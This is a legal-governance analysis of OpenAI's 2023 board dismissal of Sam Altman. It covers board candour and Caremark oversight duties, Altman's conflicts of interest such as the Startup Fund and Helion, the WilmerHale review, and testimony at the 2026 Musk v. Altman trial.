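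Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified the day after the jury saw Toner's deposition. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and she left after it dissolved her team at the end of 2024. SarkariForms, which reposted a news report on that week's witnesses, groups her testimony with accounts of OpenAI launching products without proper safety reviews or the board's knowledge. But Campbell was not a director, and the events she described in most detail came after Altman's dismissal in 2023. Her testimony gives some reason to think that safety reviews were under commercial pressure, but it is much weaker evidence of what Altman told the directors a year or two earlier.

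### Altman's denial

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026). *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) also reports that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He blamed "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and denied having misled anyone in the company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

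This is mainly a denial of intent. If a judge believed it, it would be a good answer to an accusation of bad faith. It is also plausible on GPT-4 Turbo, since a busy chief executive can misunderstand a lawyer or repeat only part of what the lawyer said. If Murati is right about Kwon, her testimony establishes that the statement was wrong, but not that Altman knew it was.

It is less useful on the ChatGPT launch, because an officer can fail to make the reasonable effort that the Restatement of Agency requires without meaning to deceive anyone. For example, a chief executive who never thought to tell the board may have been careless without being dishonest.

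### Was there a reporting system?

Since OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, a plaintiff would start with the first branch of *Caremark* and try to show that the directors had no reporting system at all. That would be very difficult because the board held meetings, watched a demonstration of the most advanced model, and received at least one email about an upcoming release. Toner complained that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about safety processes, which implies that they were receiving some information about them.

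A plaintiff would answer with *Marchand*, where regular briefings on operations did not make up for the board's lack of a system for hearing about food safety. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is the safety of its models. Toner said that the board existed explicitly to put the public-good mission ahead of profit, which made model safety central to its work. It is not clear that any standing rule required managers to tell the directors about planned releases or send them the Deployment Safety Board's decisions. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the organisation's leadership to keep the board informed. Every board relies on its organisation's leadership for information, but that reliance is worrying if the leadership is one person.

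The plaintiff would also quote Toner. *Caremark* calls for a reporting system that the directors themselves consider adequate, and Toner's testimony that she was used to the board being poorly informed suggests she did not think it had one.

Even so, the directors would probably win on this point, because a mediocre system run in good faith satisfies *Caremark*. OpenAI's outside directors seem to have had a poor system and some false reports, whereas Blue Bell's directors, on the facts alleged, had no system for monitoring the risk.

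### Was the launch material?

Altman had to volunteer only material facts, which Delaware's judges define by their importance to a decision by the directors.

Sam Altman's best argument is that ChatGPT did not look important on November 29, 2022. The staff's most optimistic guess was 100,000 users. The model was weaker than one the directors had already seen. The board had no vote pending, so the information could not have affected a decision. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its court pleadings that ChatGPT attracted users "on an unprecedented scale", but that describes what happened after the launch. Mrs Justice Falk refused to judge the Kids Company trustees by what they could not have known, and a chief executive deserves the same treatment.

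The argument about the missing vote is the weakest of these. Directors cannot put a launch on the agenda if they don't know about it, so under this argument a chief executive could make any fact immaterial by withholding it until it was too late for the board to decide anything. The Restatement avoids this problem because it does not require a pending decision. It also covers facts that officers have reason to know the corporation would want.

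On that test, the October email counts against Altman. He had told the directors two months earlier about a planned release of a model at about the level of GPT-3. That plan involved giving away the model itself, which OpenAI could never reverse, whereas it could switch ChatGPT off. This difference may be why he thought only the earlier release needed the board. But ChatGPT was a product for the general public from an organisation whose board was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. Even if only 10,000 people had signed up, a director might have had questions such as whether the safety staff had seen it.

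Reasonable judges could differ on whether the launch was material beforehand, but the question is much less close for later launches. If Zilis is right that the whole board objected, Altman knew from then on that the directors wanted to hear about releases in advance, and he could no longer say that he had not realised they would care.

The Indian test raises a different issue, because its importance does not depend on how many people used it. A model reached the public without going through the procedure for checking models before release. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy, by which she meant, according to Robertson and colleagues, that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety. If nobody can measure safety directly, a director has to rely largely on whether the people responsible have checked, and would want to know if they had not. A skipped review therefore seems material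 even for a small test, provided that Altman knew about it.

GPT-4 Turbo did go through the review, so there was no failure of the control to report. But the directors would have wanted to know that the chief executive had given a senior colleague a false reason to skip it. An executive is unlikely to volunteer that about himself, which is a reason for a board to have other sources. In this case the directors received the screenshots anyway.

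### Directors who were used to it

Toner made her remark about being used to an uninformed board as a criticism of Altman, adding that it had led her to believe he "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026), she testified that directors routinely went uninformed about major developments, not only the ChatGPT launch.

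That testimony would help a lawyer suing the directors. Judge Gesell faulted Sibley Hospital's trustees because they let the treasurer keep them uninformed for years and did nothing about it. A director who believes that the chief executive doesn't want oversight has a reason to insist on it, and the board could have passed a resolution requiring notice before any release to the public. In late 2022 the directors who were not executives had the votes, since there were at least five of them and apparently only three executives. Their right to inspect records was less useful for a product they had never heard of.

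If, in January 2023, the board had required Altman to give a week's notice of every release and attach the Deployment Safety Board's decision, the directors would have looked for that decision on GPT-4 Turbo without needing to suspect a problem. Gesell ordered roughly the same thing at Sibley.

In their defence, the directors did ask questions, at least on Toner's account. She said in 2024 that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", which he could only do if someone had raised the matter. Directors in Delaware may rely in good faith on what an officer tells them. A plausible explanation from a successful chief executive is normally enough the first time, but it is less clear how many times directors can accept one. McCauley testified that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and from then on they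 could not safely rely on his word alone.

Before the dismissal, the directors also discussed adding an AI safety expert to the board. Toner testified that Altman stalled and contributed significantly to a deadlock. In April 2023, Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. Toner thought the real reason was D'Angelo's more active governance. Altman may have considered the conflict real, since D'Angelo's company sold access to AI models, including some from OpenAI's competitors. But if Toner is right, a director who pressed for information risked losing their seat on the board.

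By the autumn of 2023, three of the board's six members were executives, so the outside directors could no longer outvote them. That helps excuse the outside directors' conduct in 2023. Their conduct is hardest to explain in the months just after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when they had a majority, a clear example of what had gone wrong and, according to Zilis, a unanimous view of it. Complaining to the chief executive was a reasonable first step, but a written rule would have been a better second step and would have taken very little effort.

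### A lawful launch and the duty to monitor

Nobody in these accounts alleges that releasing ChatGPT broke the law. When and how cautiously to release a product is normally a business decision, and Delaware judges have been very reluctant to extend the *Caremark* duty to monitor to business risk. On this view, that duty did not cover the launch, and the directors' complaint was about management rather than law.

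The opposing view is based on OpenAI's status as a charity bound by its purpose. If that purpose included developing AI safely, a release that ignored safety might be more than a business risk. A serious failure by a widely used AI system could also be the kind of "corporate trauma" that some judges have mentioned alongside lawbreaking.

The first view is stronger for ChatGPT. Releasing a chatbot is a recognisable way to pursue a mission of benefiting humanity, and people who share that mission can disagree about whether the release was wise. The launch resembles the dull summer camp more than the conference hotel. To bring the launch within the duty, a plaintiff would need evidence that the directors or Altman knew it was contrary to the charity's purpose, and the testimony about the launch contains no such evidence.

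The missed review in India comes closer to a legal compliance failure, but it was probably still a business matter, because an internal safety procedure is not a law and an organisation can usually change or waive its own rules. The directors of a charity whose purpose was safe AI would face more legal risk if they knew managers were repeatedly skipping the main safety check and chose to do nothing. The India episode involved only one test, and the directors did not ignore it, since McCauley named it among their reasons for dismissing Altman.

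This also makes the second branch of *Caremark*, knowingly ignoring red flags, a poor fit. About a year passed between ChatGPT's launch and the dismissal, which is slow. But the directors objected and tried other remedies first, and under the second *McDonald's* ruling, the law presumes that directors choose their response to a red flag in good faith.

### Altman's possible breach and the directors'

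A failure by the directors would not excuse one by Altman, any more than the board's poor supervision excused the chief executive in *Macmillan*. Altman's position is different in each episode:

- **ChatGPT.** There is good evidence that he did not tell the outside directors, and a real argument that he did not have to. A finding of carelessness is possible, but bad faith looks unlikely.
- **India.** The omission is more serious, but the case depends on what he knew about Microsoft's test and when.
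- **The three enhancements.** If he told the directors that the safety board had approved all three, and knew that it had not, this would be a clear breach of the duty of candour. The public evidence is too thin to say that he did.
- **GPT-4 Turbo.** A knowing lie to Murati would be disloyal even though she was not a director, because its purpose would be to get round a safety control. An honest mistake would not be.

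Brockman and Sutskever were directors as well as executives, and Brockman tweeted ChatGPT's user numbers within days of the launch. The duty of directors to be candid with one another applied to them as much as to Altman. They may have assumed that he had told the others. If so, their mistake was understandable, but a director who works inside the organisation is better placed than anyone to check.

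The realistic criticism of the outside directors is that they took too little care over their own sources of information, which is a milder charge than bad faith. Delaware's threshold for carelessness is gross negligence, and a judge would probably not find that here, because the directors asked questions, objected to the ChatGPT launch, and eventually acted. They would be at more risk under an ordinary-care standard like Pennsylvania's, mainly for the months after November 2022.

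A suit for damages against any of them would also have to prove a loss. Piedmont Exedra reported that by the time of the trial the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit company was estimated at $200 billion, so it is hard to argue that the charity lost money because nobody warned its board about ChatGPT. A critic might say that the launch set off a commercial race that damaged the charity's purpose, but a court would have no obvious way to put a dollar value on that damage. An attorney general who wanted to act on these facts would do better to ask for what Gesell ordered, a written rule about what the directors must receive and when.

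Unlike a plaintiff, the board did not have to prove that Altman had breached a duty, because directors can dismiss a chief executive whose reports they no longer believe. A launch too small to be legally material can still give directors good reason to wonder what else they have not heard about.

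## OpenAI: the chief executive's interests and what the board was told

In 2021 OpenAI launched a venture fund to invest in young AI companies. The fund carried OpenAI's name, and the companies it backed got early access to OpenAI's models, but Sam Altman legally owned it. According to Helen Toner's deposition, the directors worked this out in 2023, after people at a dinner questioned one of them about it.

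Altman also owned large stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. The law is stricter about disclosing such interests than about telling the board of a product launch.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

A venture fund is usually a partnership. Limited partners supply most of the money and have little say in how the fund uses it. A general partner picks the investments, normally in return for a yearly fee and a share of the profits, called carried interest.

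Altman raised the Startup Fund's money from outside limited partners and made its investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). The money came from OpenAI's partners, such as Microsoft, and NDTV notes that OpenAI itself was not an investor. Fan and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that this is unusual, because companies normally finance their own venture arms. They put the fund's commitments at $175 million and the gross value of its assets in 2023 at $325 million.

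In a statement that Quartz reprinted, OpenAI responded that the arrangement was temporary and involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". TBPN Digest (2025), a second-hand summary of an account of Altman's dismissal, also describes him as taking no fees or carried interest.

If that is true, he gave up a good deal of money. The general partner of a fund this size would customarily collect a 2% fee, about $3.5 million a year, and 20% of the profits, roughly $30 million if the fund sold its investments at their 2023 value. It is unclear who, if anyone, was entitled to it instead.

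The temporary arrangement lasted well over two years. The fund made its first sale to investors in October 2021, according to VCBeast, a database of venture funds. A March 29, 2024 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) moved control to Ian Hathaway, who had been a partner at the fund since 2021. This was four months after Altman's dismissal and return.

### How the directors found out

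In a deposition excerpt that Heath published, Toner said that founders and investors at a dinner asked Adam D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's investors. D'Angelo then emailed the board, including Altman, to ask. In the exchange that followed, she said, the directors learned that Altman was, "as I understand it, the owner of the fund".

Their first worry was that OpenAI was giving its engineers' time to the fund's companies, and that the benefit might go to people other than OpenAI's investors. Their second was about Altman. Toner said he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI, and had not disclosed his "financial stake" in the fund.

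That phrase goes further than the other evidence. Owning the general partner gave Altman legal control, but Toner's published testimony does not identify any money he stood to make from it. She may have treated ownership itself as a financial stake.

Executives' explanations for the structure also changed, according to TBPN Digest. They first called it a temporary tax measure, then said it had been the faster way to set up the fund. Both could be true, but a director who hears two different explanations will naturally wonder whether there is another reason.

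D'Angelo had joined the board in 2018, three years before the fund existed, so he should have heard about its ownership if anyone had told the directors at the outset. His email suggests that nobody did, or at least not clearly enough for him to remember.

### The Y Combinator stake

Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. At the 2026 trial, Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him for not mentioning an indirect interest, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman held this interest through a fund run by Y Combinator, the startup programme he used to lead. OpenAI's web page about its structure acknowledged the stake in 2023, describing it as a small investment that the fund had made before Altman worked at OpenAI full-time.

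That page makes it hard to argue that Altman was hiding the stake from the board by then. But the value of his share is not public, and there is no good evidence of what he told the directors about the stake, or when. Even a trivial stake was worth mentioning to a board that counted him among the directors with no financial interest.

### Companies that did business with OpenAI

Molo also showed the jury a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had dealt with OpenAI. His holdings in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). The table lists the five holdings with known values and adds details from GeekWire's report of Altman's testimony.

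| Company | Altman's stake | Dealing with OpenAI | Did he step aside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion, fusion power | About $1.7 billion, roughly a third of the company | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 on future power | He says he was "recused from it on both sides" in 2024 and did not sign |
| Stripe, payments | $633 million | Payment services | Only a general statement that he recused himself as appropriate |
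| Reddit, social media | More than $600 million when it went public in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | $200 million data deal in 2024 | He took part in the negotiations; he says the board kept the final decision |
| Retro Biosciences, anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Partnership | Only the general statement |
| Cerebras, chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal | Only the general statement |

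The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict. If the Cerebras deal had raised that company's value by 10%, Altman would have gained $320,000, a small sum relative to his net worth, which Forbes puts at $4 billion. A 10% rise at Helion would have brought him about $170 million. However, 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that the value of his Cerebras stake rose more than sixfold within about six months.

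**Helion** is the most serious case. Altman first invested in 2015, put in $375 million in 2021, and chaired its board until March 2026. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. His testimony, as reported, does not establish whether the directors knew that he owned about a third of Helion.

Altman later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to a letter to him from the House Oversight Committee (2026) that relied on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Helion's previous valuation was $5.4 billion, so the deal would have raised the value of his stake on paper from $1.7 billion to around $11 billion. According to the letter, some employees avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they feared their comments would end up in court.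 That should worry a board, because unwritten objections are unlikely to reach the directors.

OpenAI turned the investment down but agreed on rights to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion used the agreement to attract other investors, according to Shopifreaks' *A WSJ report finds Sam Altman sought OpenAI investment in companies* (2026). OpenAI has never bought any power from Helion, but an agreement with a famous customer can raise a startup's value before any money changes hands. A director who looked only at what OpenAI would pay could have missed most of the deal's value to Altman.

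Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, which some people find reassuring. A group of Republican attorneys general see it as a problem. They wrote to the SEC that his finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Their concern is reasonable, because a chief executive who owns a third of a supplier and has no direct stake in the buyer gains more from a deal that favours the supplier.

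### What "recused" covered

When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". That definition doesn't cover proposing, vouching for or negotiating a deal. Altman negotiated the Reddit deal but still called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal" because other people were in the room and the board would approve the terms. By his account, the two companies reached the deal in mediation, with a lawsuit threatened, and the board asked him to join the talks because nobody knew more about the matter.

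A board can reasonably make that choice if it knows what the negotiator owns. Altman's definition is a bigger problem in the Helion case, because he brought the idea to the board. He used a broader definition in March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board to Enable OpenAI Fusion*, when he wrote that he would "still be recused from negotiations" with Helion after leaving its board.

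Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after Altman's dismissal, testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, but Taylor could not speak from experience about what the earlier board knew. In its letter, the House Oversight Committee quoted a report that the lack of disclosure had made it "impossible to understand" how Altman might benefit from OpenAI's deals. The new board created an audit committee to review such conflicts but did not publish the details.

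In his 2025 deposition, Altman said he could not list every company that had dealt with OpenAI, because "our conflicts committee keeps track of all this". A committee with a written list is clearly better than relying on his memory. He also testified that OpenAI had not yet done business with Helion, which is accurate only if the 2024 agreement doesn't count as business.

### The law on conflicts in Delaware

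Section 144 of the Delaware Code, which legislators rewrote in 2025, generally extends to nonprofits and covers deals in which a director or officer has an interest. It protects the insider from liability over the conflict in either of two ways that a charity can readily use:

- **Informed approval.** All members of the board, or of the committee that decides, know the material facts about the interest and the deal. Those facts include the insider's part in starting or negotiating it. A majority of the disinterested directors on that body then approve in good faith and without gross negligence.
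- **Fairness.** The deal was fair to the corporation. A court considers how the insider dealt with the corporation as well as the price, so concealment counts against the insider.

A Delaware board that learns of an insider's interest in a deal only after the deal is done has not given informed approval. It can ask a court to undo the deal or make the insider pay, but it may lose if the insider proves that the terms and the dealing were fair. Even if the deal was fair, a chief executive who hid an interest may still have breached the duty of candour, and the board can dismiss him for it.

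Directors also need to know about one another's interests. Greg Brockman, a director until November 2023, told the court that he held stakes in two startups Altman had backed and in Altman's family fund. If he held them while on the board, the other directors needed to know before counting him as disinterested in a deal involving those investments.

### California's stricter rule

Section 5233 of the California Corporations Code covers any transaction between a charity and someone else in which one of the charity's directors has a "material financial interest". With a few exceptions, such as directors' pay, the interested director is safe only if the attorney general or a court approves the deal, or if all of the following are true:

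1. The charity entered the deal for its own benefit.
2. The terms were fair and reasonable to the charity at the time.
3. Before the deal took effect, a majority of the directors in office approved it in good faith, without counting the interested director's vote, and knew the material facts about the deal and the interest.
4. The board reasonably concluded beforehand that the charity could not get a better arrangement with reasonable effort, or that was in fact the case.

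A fair price is therefore not enough. A committee's approval is enough only if the full board could not practically approve the deal in time, and the board must then ratify it at its next meeting. If a California board discovers a director's interest after an ordinary deal, it can't fix the problem with a late vote, although a New York board sometimes can. It would have to seek approval from the attorney general or a court. Otherwise a judge may order the director to hand over profits, return property or pay damages, considering whether the director acted in good faith. The attorney general has ten years to sue.

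Section 5233 probably does not govern OpenAI's nonprofit directly, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. It also covers only deals to which the charity itself is a party, and OpenAI does most of its business through its for-profit company. A chief executive could therefore have a large interest in a subsidiary's contract without the section applying. California's attorney general would probably still treat the section as a reasonable standard for how a careful charity behaves.

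### Does control without profit count?

Under the California wording, Altman has a good argument that he had no "material financial interest" in the Startup Fund if he put no money into it and could take none out. He was holding the fund for OpenAI's convenience, much as a lawyer might hold the title to a client's house.

Delaware's current definition of an interest is broader and covers any benefit, financial or not, that would reasonably be expected to impair a director's objectivity. Choosing which startups receive $175 million brings influence and the gratitude of founders, which are valuable to a chief executive with a large investment portfolio of his own. A judge might still find these benefits too vague to count as an interest.

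The duty of candour is a better basis for the directors' complaint, because it covers material facts of any kind. If a treasurer kept a charity's savings in an account under his own name, the board would want to know, even if he never withdrew any money. It would also want to know what would happen to the account if he left.

For five days in November 2023, the chief executive OpenAI's board had just dismissed still legally owned the fund that carried OpenAI's name. Fan and Nguyen quote a press report that this could have been a major issue if he had not been reinstated. His ownership was therefore material whether or not he made money from it.

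### "Everyone knew he invested"

Altman was a famous investor long before ChatGPT, and the directors knew that he owned stakes in many startups. His side can fairly argue that they should have asked for a list. After the House Oversight Committee and others raised the issue of his conflicts of interest, he testified that he had fully disclosed them.

General knowledge does not satisfy either statute, however, because both require directors to know the material facts about the particular interest. A director may know that a chief executive invests in energy companies without knowing that he owns a third of the one under discussion. Sibley Hospital's trustees presumably knew that some of their colleagues were bankers, but Judge Gesell still required the trustees to list their banking ties in writing.

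What the directors knew does count against them in judging whether they met their own duty of care. A board whose chief executive has dozens of outside investments has an obvious reason to require a list of them. The outside directors would have had trouble explaining why they didn't get one before considering Helion in late 2022.

### Could the directors have looked it up?

A director could have learned from public records, in an afternoon, that Altman ran the OpenAI Startup Fund, and probably that he owned its manager. Altman was the only related person named on the fund's original SEC filing, according to VCBeast. The fund's management company registered with the SEC in December 2021, and FINTRX's *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC* lists its owners as a company and an individual but names neither. Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a blogger's analysis, relied on filings that anyone could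 search.

The filings are evidence that Altman wasn't trying to keep the arrangement secret, since people who want to hide something don't usually register it with a federal regulator. They are much weaker evidence of disclosure. The test under section 144 is what the directors were told or actually knew, and section 5233 also requires actual knowledge. A director has little reason to search a government database for the owner of a fund that carries OpenAI's name, because most people would assume that OpenAI owned it.

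On the public evidence, Altman probably should have told the board that he owned the fund, but the case that he profited from it is weak. Several missing facts could change that assessment:

- whether the directors of 2021 approved the structure, and what any minutes say about it;
- what Altman wrote in reply to D'Angelo's email;
- who was entitled to the general partner's share of the profits;
- whether the fund invested in any company in which Altman also held a personal stake.

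OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may provide some answers. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, reported that the company had filed for one confidentially and expected closer scrutiny of its deals with insiders. The last of the missing facts matters most, because if the fund's money raised the value of something Altman already owned, he had a financial interest in the fund's decisions even if he received no fee or share of its profits.

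## How the OpenAI allegations were tested: the 2024 review and the 2026 trial

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with the directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023). A law firm examined the accusation that winter, and witnesses repeated it under oath in 2026, but nobody has publicly ruled on whether it was true.

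### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board, with Taylor as chair. The new board asked the two of them to oversee a review of what had happened. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to a December 8 update from OpenAI (2023).

WilmerHale's task was to review Altman's dismissal as chief executive and the removal of Altman and Greg Brockman from the board. Its lawyers looked at problems that people had raised with the old board, and at others they found themselves. They went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. The review ended in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

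- a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal;
- the board's public statement gave an accurate account of its decision and its reasons;
- worries about product safety, security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances or what it told outsiders such as investors and customers did not cause the decision;
- the directors expected the dismissal to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company;
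- they acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond;
- they had broad discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The last finding, which Altman's supporters tend to quote, settles very little, because a board is rarely obliged to dismiss a chief executive, even one who has misled it. The finding is consistent with Altman having lied to the directors several times or having merely communicated badly. Similarly, the finding about the public statement confirms that the directors dismissed Altman for the reason they gave, but not that they were right about him.

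The finding on product safety is probably compatible with Tasha McCauley's testimony, even though she counted a skipped safety review among the reasons for the dismissal. A director can object to a false or missing report about a safety review without believing that the model was dangerous. According to the summary, WilmerHale also ruled out concern about what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but the old board's complaint was about what Altman told the directors.

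Taylor told reporters that the review had also "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). He was describing the decision to dismiss Altman, so the conclusion does not answer a *Caremark* claim, which would concern the board's oversight. There is no published finding on how well the directors monitored Altman in the year before the dismissal.

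### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI never released WilmerHale's report. The company's summary contains nothing specific about the ChatGPT launch, the Deployment Safety Board or the Startup Fund, so outsiders cannot tell which of the directors' complaints the lawyers thought were true, or whether they reached a view on each.

The lawyers also worked for a committee of directors who had to keep working with Altman, and the board decided what to release. A private law firm cannot compel anyone to talk. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees and current and former directors had cooperated, but nobody cross-examined them in public. These limits don't prove the findings wrong, and WilmerHale did accept the old board's account of its own reasons, which a firm that only wanted to please the new board might have avoided doing.

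Along with the review, the board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created new committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also elected three new outside directors and returned Altman to the board.

The conflict policy addressed a real gap, and later that month Altman gave up control of the Startup Fund. The hotline might also have helped with ChatGPT. At least one employee had wondered whether the board knew about the release and could have asked through the hotline. But none of the announced measures required managers to tell the directors about a launch beforehand, which would have most directly addressed the old board's complaint. The unpublished guidelines may contain such a rule.

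It is equally hard for outsiders to judge how well the measures work. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when it has to publish so little.

### The new directors and the old ones

When the review ended, Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." The board then had only three members, Taylor, Summers and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo had been on the board that dismissed Altman and was the director who had asked who owned the Startup Fund. If he joined in the board's conclusion, his support is better evidence for Altman than the two newcomers' support, though he may also have thought that OpenAI could not survive a second dismissal.

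The WilmerHale review did not persuade Helen Toner. Two months after it, she made detailed public allegations about ChatGPT, the fund and the safety processes. OpenAI responded partly by citing the review, but the published findings do not address her specific allegations.

McCauley was just as critical in the deposition that the jury saw in 2026. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said the directors had "buckets of concerns", covering Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior managers. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a reposted Business Insider article, reports that she also described a crisis every few months and an email from Ilya Sutskever about "dozens of pages" of examples of chaos or lies.

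Wang reports that Sutskever testified he had spent months gathering this evidence. Sutskever also said he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year, and he called the dismissal a "Hail Mary". Within days he voted to bring Altman back, and he said he regretted removing him.

His evidence slightly qualifies WilmerHale's criticism of the old board. One director had compiled a long file, so the board did not act on a whim. But the directors apparently never asked Altman to respond to the file, so they could not find out which examples he could explain. Directors do not need to hold a hearing before they dismiss a chief executive, and Delaware's business judgment rule would give them a strong defence, but acting without Altman's response was a poor way to find out the truth. Some trial witnesses blamed the episode on bad legal advice. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance,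 Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

### A donor's lawsuit

The trial of *Musk v. Altman* opened in federal court in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Elon Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and left its board in February 2018. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI held the money for a specific purpose. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken the trust's terms by building a profit-making business and enriching themselves, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed and up to $134 billion returned to the nonprofit.

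OpenAI (2025) tried to end the case early by arguing that Musk had no standing, or legal right to sue, and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments on January 15, 2026. Her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), is more useful to other charities than the verdict.

Musk could not sue as a director because he had resigned years earlier, so he needed an interest in OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers held that he had one as a donor. She relied on the 2012 third edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of trust law, which includes the person who creates a charitable trust among those who may enforce it. The second edition had excluded that person. She also relied on a 2005 decision in which a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship the donor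 had endowed at UCLA.

Much of Musk's money had gone through donor-advised funds. Another charity holds and legally owns the money in such a fund, while the donor recommends where it should go. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any interest in the money. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, partly because that rule would leave many charitable gifts with no one to enforce their terms.

OpenAI also argued that California's statute on who may sue did not apply to a Delaware nonprofit. The judge held that it did, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets, operated, and allegedly breached its duties in California. Her holding concerned who can bring a case, so it does not establish that California's standard of care applies to the directors of a Delaware charity.

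Even on this generous view, Musk could enforce only the terms he said he had attached to his gifts, which were that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source. He did not claim to have required managers to keep the directors informed. A donor who gives for a charity's general purposes is in an even weaker position, because such a gift does not create a trust.

### What Schizer told the jury

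The board's oversight came up anyway, mainly in the testimony of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired to explain how nonprofits normally behave. He had never testified as an expert before. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 so far.

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Schizer about a series of events. In one, as Molo described it, Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board cannot accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is core to OpenAI's mission. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. He also said that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. Asked about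 products launched without the directors' knowledge, and about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 before a safety review, he said it was "a big problem" if the chief executive was withholding information.

Schizer's opinions all depended on facts that Molo told him to assume. He had no knowledge of his own about what Altman had said to anyone, and it was not his job to decide that. At least one assumption was doubtful because it contradicted Mira Murati's testimony. If she was right, Schizer's opinion about releasing an unreviewed model does not apply to GPT-4 Turbo. His opinion about the false statement still applies, provided that Altman made the statement and knew it was false.

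Schizer was also describing custom rather than law. A judge deciding whether directors took ordinary care might well consider what careful boards usually do, but under *Caremark*, departing from good practice does not make directors liable unless they acted in bad faith. The phrase "cannot accept" leaves open what a board should do next. A formal warning, a new reporting rule and a dismissal would all fit it, and the second *McDonald's* ruling gives directors wide freedom to choose among them.

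The defence lawyer questioned Schizer's expertise in cross-examination, and Schizer agreed that he was no authority on AI. That mattered little, because nobody needs to understand a language model to judge whether a board should tolerate being lied to. The lawyer was more effective on money. He pointed to the nonprofit's $200 billion stake in the business and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

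### What OpenAI's experts answered

OpenAI called its own experts on May 13. John Coates, a professor at Harvard Law School, told the jury that Schizer was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. He disputed Schizer's claim that the nonprofit had given up too much in Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without properly valuing what it received in return. He also objected that some of Schizer's opinions were not supported by numbers. Coates accepted that the nonprofit would own a larger share if OpenAI had never taken outside money, but it would be a share of "a much smaller pie", according to Lopatto (2026).

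Daniel Hemel, a tax law specialist, addressed OpenAI's structure, which Musk's lawyers had compared to a museum whose gift shop had taken over. Hemel had found that 92% of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Some of these subsidiaries are larger than the charities that own them. He gave the example of the Hershey chocolate company, owned by a trust that runs a school for poor children in Pennsylvania. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has.

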